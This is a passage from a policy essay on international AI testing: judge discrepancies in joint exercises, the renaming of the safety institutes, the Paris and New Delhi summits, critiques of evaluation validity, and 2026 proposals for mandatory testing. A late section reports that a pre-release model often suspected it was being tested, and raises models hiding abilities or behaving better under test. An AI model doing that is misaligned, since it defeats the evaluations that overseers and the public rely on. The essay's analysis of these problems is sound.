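The discrepancy rate between the LLM judges and human reviewers ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In most languages the judges were too lenient, so a government that relied on them alone would have thought the agents safer than its own reviewers did. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the humans. AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, concludes that LLM judges cannot yet reliably replace people for this work.

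In the cybersecurity strand, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two open models hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Higher temperatures worsened one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. The choice of test mattered most, as both models did much worse on Cybench than on Intercode.

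The strand also showed that relying on one attempt is risky. Each model tried every task ten times, and on about half of the Intercode tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Five runs reduced the uncertainty considerably, but another five reduced it only slightly more.

### Already released models and unequal roles

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was safe. The Network warned in February 2025 that its results did not indicate whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release", and the July report also gave priority to method. The models named in the pilot and the multilingual exercise were already public. This was sensible for research on method, but it means the Network has published no joint test of the kind the Bletchley plan was about, in which several governments examine an unreleased model and agree on what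 they found. The joint British and American tests of late 2024 came closer but involved only two countries.

Control over the exercises was also uneven. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded the role each member played in each exercise, 29 roles in all. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Most other members ran at least some tests of their own, but Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya's contribution grew from reviewing Kiswahili responses to writing ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran those tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework.

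Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" and recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. They also caution that readers cannot tell from published records whether an institute chose its role, and that a missing record does not prove that an institute ran no tests. Canada is rich, so lack of money is not an obvious explanation.

When several institutes run the same test, they can check whether they get the same result. In the pilot, Singapore's maths score looked wrong only when compared with the scores of two other institutes that had run the same problems. Having one institute run every test has the advantage of keeping the settings the same, but the other countries would have to take its figures on trust, which is a weak basis for the Bletchley idea that governments could rely on each other's tests.

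### The institutes and the Network change their names

The British and American institutes received new instructions along with their new names in 2025, as governments turned towards adoption and national security. Britain's change came first, on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work "won't change". Ten days later, a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) still included risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

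The American change in June went further. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to oppose "burdensome" regulation abroad. An institute with these instructions can still help develop shared tests, but it has a reason to resist other governments' attempts to turn those tests into rules.

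The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, although the exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench. The reorganisation a month earlier may explain its absence, but this is a guess. The United States remained in the Network and hosted its December meeting in San Diego. There the members dropped "AI safety institutes" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became coordinator. Its Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, explained the name change as a response to the pace of AI and linked the work to public trust and adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives different aims for American participation, including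 promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence".

### What the members have agreed on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they start
- report their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose settings that fit the purpose, whether that is best-case or everyday performance
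- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- show that results are robust and apply outside the test, with estimates of uncertainty
- take other languages and cultures into account

Few evaluators would disagree with any of this, but members left five questions open. They had not settled whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, what to prioritise on a limited budget, or how much to publish when details could help an attacker. They were also unsure how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone.

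By July 2026, when members met in Seoul, the Network had completed its first best-practice guidance, which gave much more specific advice. Under the guidance, evaluators should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because otherwise they may have fitted the prompts to the test. They should also check LLM judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, run each item several times, and record the model version, the provider and every relevant setting. Had a team followed these rules in 2024, it could have explained much more easily why its results differed from those of the others.

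The guidance sets out good practice for one kind of test, an existing evaluation that is scored automatically. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. The excluded methods are among the most direct ways to test for the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will turn to agents next.

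The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, although common approaches to interpreting tests were among the Network's priorities in 2024. Members have since published their own answers to some of the open questions. France's institute, for example, advises evaluators to ask first which results would change a decision. This is good advice, but it is not yet a shared rule, and two governments could follow the Network's guidance exactly, get the same score and draw opposite conclusions.

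### Was dropping "safety" a retreat?

Some critics saw the new names as a change of purpose. Carvao (2025) described the American institute as moving from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the British institute's turn towards defence and national security. Others thought little had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the American reform a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

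These arguments are about national institutes, and the case for the Network's new name is stronger. The Network never ruled on whether a model was safe, even when "safety" was in its title. Its members disagree about regulation, and the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, wants to limit what other governments require of them. The members are unlikely to agree on how much risk is too much, but they can agree on how to measure it. If they do that well, each government can set its own limit on a common scale, as CSIS suggested before the Network's launch.

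The Network's record since the change is more worrying than its new name. Adan and colleagues searched for joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none published after July 2025. The written guidance is useful, but the institutes learned much of what they know about comparability by running the same tests and seeing where their results differed.

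## The Paris summit and the case against governing by evaluations

While the institutes were comparing their tests, the leaders who met in Paris in February 2025 were mostly interested in investment and simpler rules. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with a cap of 100 at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, offered €50 billion of public money for Europe as a whole, and companies pledged another €150 billion. Macron also promised simpler rules, and DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) quotes him as saying that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

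### What the Paris statement left out

The final statement had 60 signatories, including China and the European Union. Their priorities included wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, better outcomes for workers and less environmental harm (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Some launched a platform to support "public interest" AI, with work on shared data, open models and auditing. They also backed observatories to study how AI affects jobs and energy use.

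One short paragraph of the statement dealt with safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and said they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Diplomats tend to use "note" to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The signatories promised further work on information integrity and transparency, but the statement contains nothing on model evaluations, testing before release or risk thresholds. CSIS wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is a slight exaggeration, because the signatories did want AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", though they did not say how this would be verified.

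The omission mattered more because Paris was the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks, and ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds by then. According to CSIS, no company presented its framework at the event, and several used the stage to show new products. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Cambridge AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that participants hastily moved the presentations to hotels around the city.

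Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports that a British government spokesman said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" on national security. The American delegation thought it contained too much, and Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, says the Americans objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the United Nations. The published text does not mention existential risk but still covers the other two subjects.

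Some observers doubted the British explanation and thought Britain mainly wanted to stay close to the United States. The two countries had just carried out the first joint tests of unreleased models, and now neither was part of the summit's main agreement.

Speaking for his government, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

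Some of the earlier work continued while leaders talked about investment. Bletchley had led to an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, for which AISI provided the secretariat. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part in the interim version. Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 contributors to the first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, which came out shortly before the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that the organisers had relegated discussion of it to a back room. Governments were also still building the capacity to test models. France had launched its own institute for evaluating AI, and China had announced a body that does some of the same work.

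### New Delhi moves further from testing

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, and its declaration won much wider support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, including Britain, China and the United States. The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. The endorsers recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The closest they came to evaluations was a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices.

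Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but his government still signed the declaration. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). She said that American support showed how acceptable the declaration was to the industry.

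*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary commitments by companies at the summit. The companies would publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and strengthen evaluations in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories.

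The language commitment could improve safety, since the Network had found that safeguards often worked less well outside English. But its main purpose was to make models more useful to people who do not speak English. New Delhi weakened the testing agenda further, because the companies did not promise to test for the severe risks discussed in Seoul or to let governments see models before release. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed such risks urgently in the corridors, but that the risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

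### Was the change a loss?

Many supporters of the Bletchley agenda thought Paris had abandoned it. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign the statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Ó hÉigeartaigh was just as critical, but he did not want India to restore the old agenda. He thought a single summit covering extreme risks, economic growth and social harms would produce weak results on all three. He proposed separate talks on the security of the most advanced models, starting with the British and American institutes, because even Vance's government might accept something that narrow. Testing continued in roughly this way, under agreements that American officials signed with developers in 2026, which concern national security and do not depend on a summit. The disadvantage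 is that other countries have little say, as Britain found that September when the White House asked companies to withhold their models from the British institute.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the move away from "rhetoric" about existential threats and towards human rights, inclusion and work. But they regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. Their criticism of the rhetoric applies better to some of the speeches at Bletchley than to the testing plan, because a government can test whether a model helps people make chemical weapons without believing that AI will destroy humanity. Such tests do, however, leave out most of what the three scholars care about.

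Vance had a different complaint, that talk of safety could serve large companies. As Tasioulas and colleagues recount, he argued that when industry leaders ask for strict rules, policymakers should consider whether those rules would protect the public or the leaders' market position. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation.

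This suspicion is reasonable, but it was a weak objection to the summits' voluntary tests, which placed no legal burden on new competitors. Vance's own government also soon intervened in the market. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed.

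### Do the tests detect real danger?

The political dispute was about whether governments should care about severe risks. A separate objection is that evaluations are a poor way to find those risks. In *Safety first?* (May 2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, argued that AI tests often lack validity, meaning they don't measure what their users think they measure. The paper draws on conversations with dozens of people working on evaluations.

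One of its objections is that developers can game the tests. A company can train a model on the questions that testers will use, or report only the tests on which the model does well. Government testers can partly prevent this by keeping their questions secret. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* says that the British institute withholds some details of its methods for this reason. But secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to check the work.

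Testers may also see a different version of the model from the one the public gets. Small changes to a product can have unpredictable effects and may override its safety features, so Ada warned of a "bait-and-switch". The difference matters less when testers are measuring dangerous abilities, because they want a version without safeguards anyway. But to find out whether the safeguards work, they need the version that the company will release, and a later update can make their result out of date.

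Ada's most fundamental objection was that safety depends on how people use a system. When engineers test an aircraft engine, they know fairly well what conditions it will face. A general-purpose model could end up in a search engine or a medical app, and testing the model alone reveals very little about whether either product is safe. Even for weapons, where the setting might seem less important, a lot depends on what users can do with the model's help.

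A trial published in February 2026 shows why. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI help in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A model can evidently do well on tests of biology knowledge without being much help to a beginner in the lab. Such tests could therefore exaggerate a danger, although critics usually worry that tests will miss one.

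The trial does not show that current models are harmless, because they are much stronger than the ones the novices used and a study of 153 people could miss a small effect. The trial is also an evaluation itself, of a kind that reflects Ada's point about users. But some of the most informative tests may be too slow to guide a decision about release. The trial's results came out more than half a year after the models they concerned, whereas METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 before its release.

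Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested, a problem that Ada did not discuss. Alignment evaluations examine how a model tends to behave. In December 2026 the UK's AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in one. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere. The figure makes a reassuring score harder to trust, though it does not prove that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected a test. The problem is smaller for tests of ability, because a model cannot demonstrate a skill that it lacks, though it might hide one that it has.

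Evaluators claim less for their tests than critics sometimes suggest. All Tech Is Human notes that the British institute does not certify any system as "safe" and describes the science as nascent. When it founded the institute, the UK government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that a better understanding of AI's capabilities and risks was a first step that would inform regulation. Ada accepts that tests are useful, but its associate director Andrew Strait said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that policymakers "should be wary about basing policy decisions on them alone".

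The two sides are therefore fairly close on the science. If a test finds that a model can break into a well-defended network, that is good evidence of a dangerous ability, and governments can reasonably act on it. If the test finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the test may have missed something, so it is a mistake for governments to present that result as proof of safety. Sunak's promise at Bletchley of "testing the safety" of new models made that mistake easy.

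### What should happen after a bad result?

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that even good tests would achieve little if companies could ignore them. It argued that the British arrangement was like letting a drug company set the standards for its own trials while the regulator had no power to refuse approval.

Ada wanted Parliament to give the institute and other regulators the power to demand access to models, their training data and their documentation, and to block releases or take unsafe products off the market. It warned that this would be expensive, since established safety regulators usually cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that the industry might have to pay through fees or levies.

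The comparison with medicines is persuasive about the power regulators should have, but less so about the evidence they would rely on. Drug regulators can refuse approval partly because clinical trials are trusted to measure whether a drug works and what harm it does. If tests of AI models are as unreliable as Ada says, a regulator with the power to block releases would sometimes stop harmless models and approve dangerous ones. Ada's answer was to have specialist regulators test products in the settings where people use them. That would work for a medical app, but it would help less with a model whose main danger is that a criminal might use it directly.

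Riekeles and von Thun made a different criticism in the Guardian in November 2023, arguing that the summit agenda left the dominant firms in control. The voluntary system partly supports their argument, because companies decided which models to hand over and wrote their own thresholds.

Defenders of the summits can argue that voluntary testing was the most governments could agree on. The later summits make this plausible. The United States would not sign the Paris statement, even though it required almost nothing of the country, and joined the New Delhi declaration only when there was even less to object to. Amodei adds a technical argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early laws could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers.

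Amodei runs a company that benefited from the delay, but the argument is sensible, though it is stronger for international rules than for national ones. As Ada pointed out, China and the EU made binding rules for advanced AI. Britain could have passed a law requiring access for its own institute without waiting for anyone else to agree.

### The 2026 proposals for mandatory testing

Amodei no longer thinks it is too early. In June 2026 he proposed regulating frontier AI somewhat like aircraft. A government agency, or government-authorised private testers, would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with protections against political favouritism.

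In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft Senate bill that would give AI firms a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under a confidential Anthropic proposal that leaked a month later, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

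These figures define how much harm would be too much, which most companies' frameworks fail to do. But like other risk thresholds, they depend on estimates that evaluations alone cannot supply, and a company that disagreed with an estimate could dispute it in court on many points.

Amodei went further in November, setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the general pace of progress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the testing would be mandatory and that the government could block training and internal use as well as public release. These broader powers would address a gap in pre-release testing, which comes too late if a model is already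 dangerous inside the company that built it. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He wrote that testing and compliance are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

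The part about small models looks mistaken if the law covers only frontier models, as Amodei proposes. Sacks has a better case about new companies that want to build frontier models, since they would face the same costs as Anthropic with far less money. Exempting smaller developers also has a drawback, because safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and modify. People can support regulation without trusting Anthropic's motives. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

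None of this was law by early December 2026. The leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said that AI legislation will be a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that some Republicans might now work with them. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any AI legislation that passes, in which case supporters would need enough votes to override the veto.
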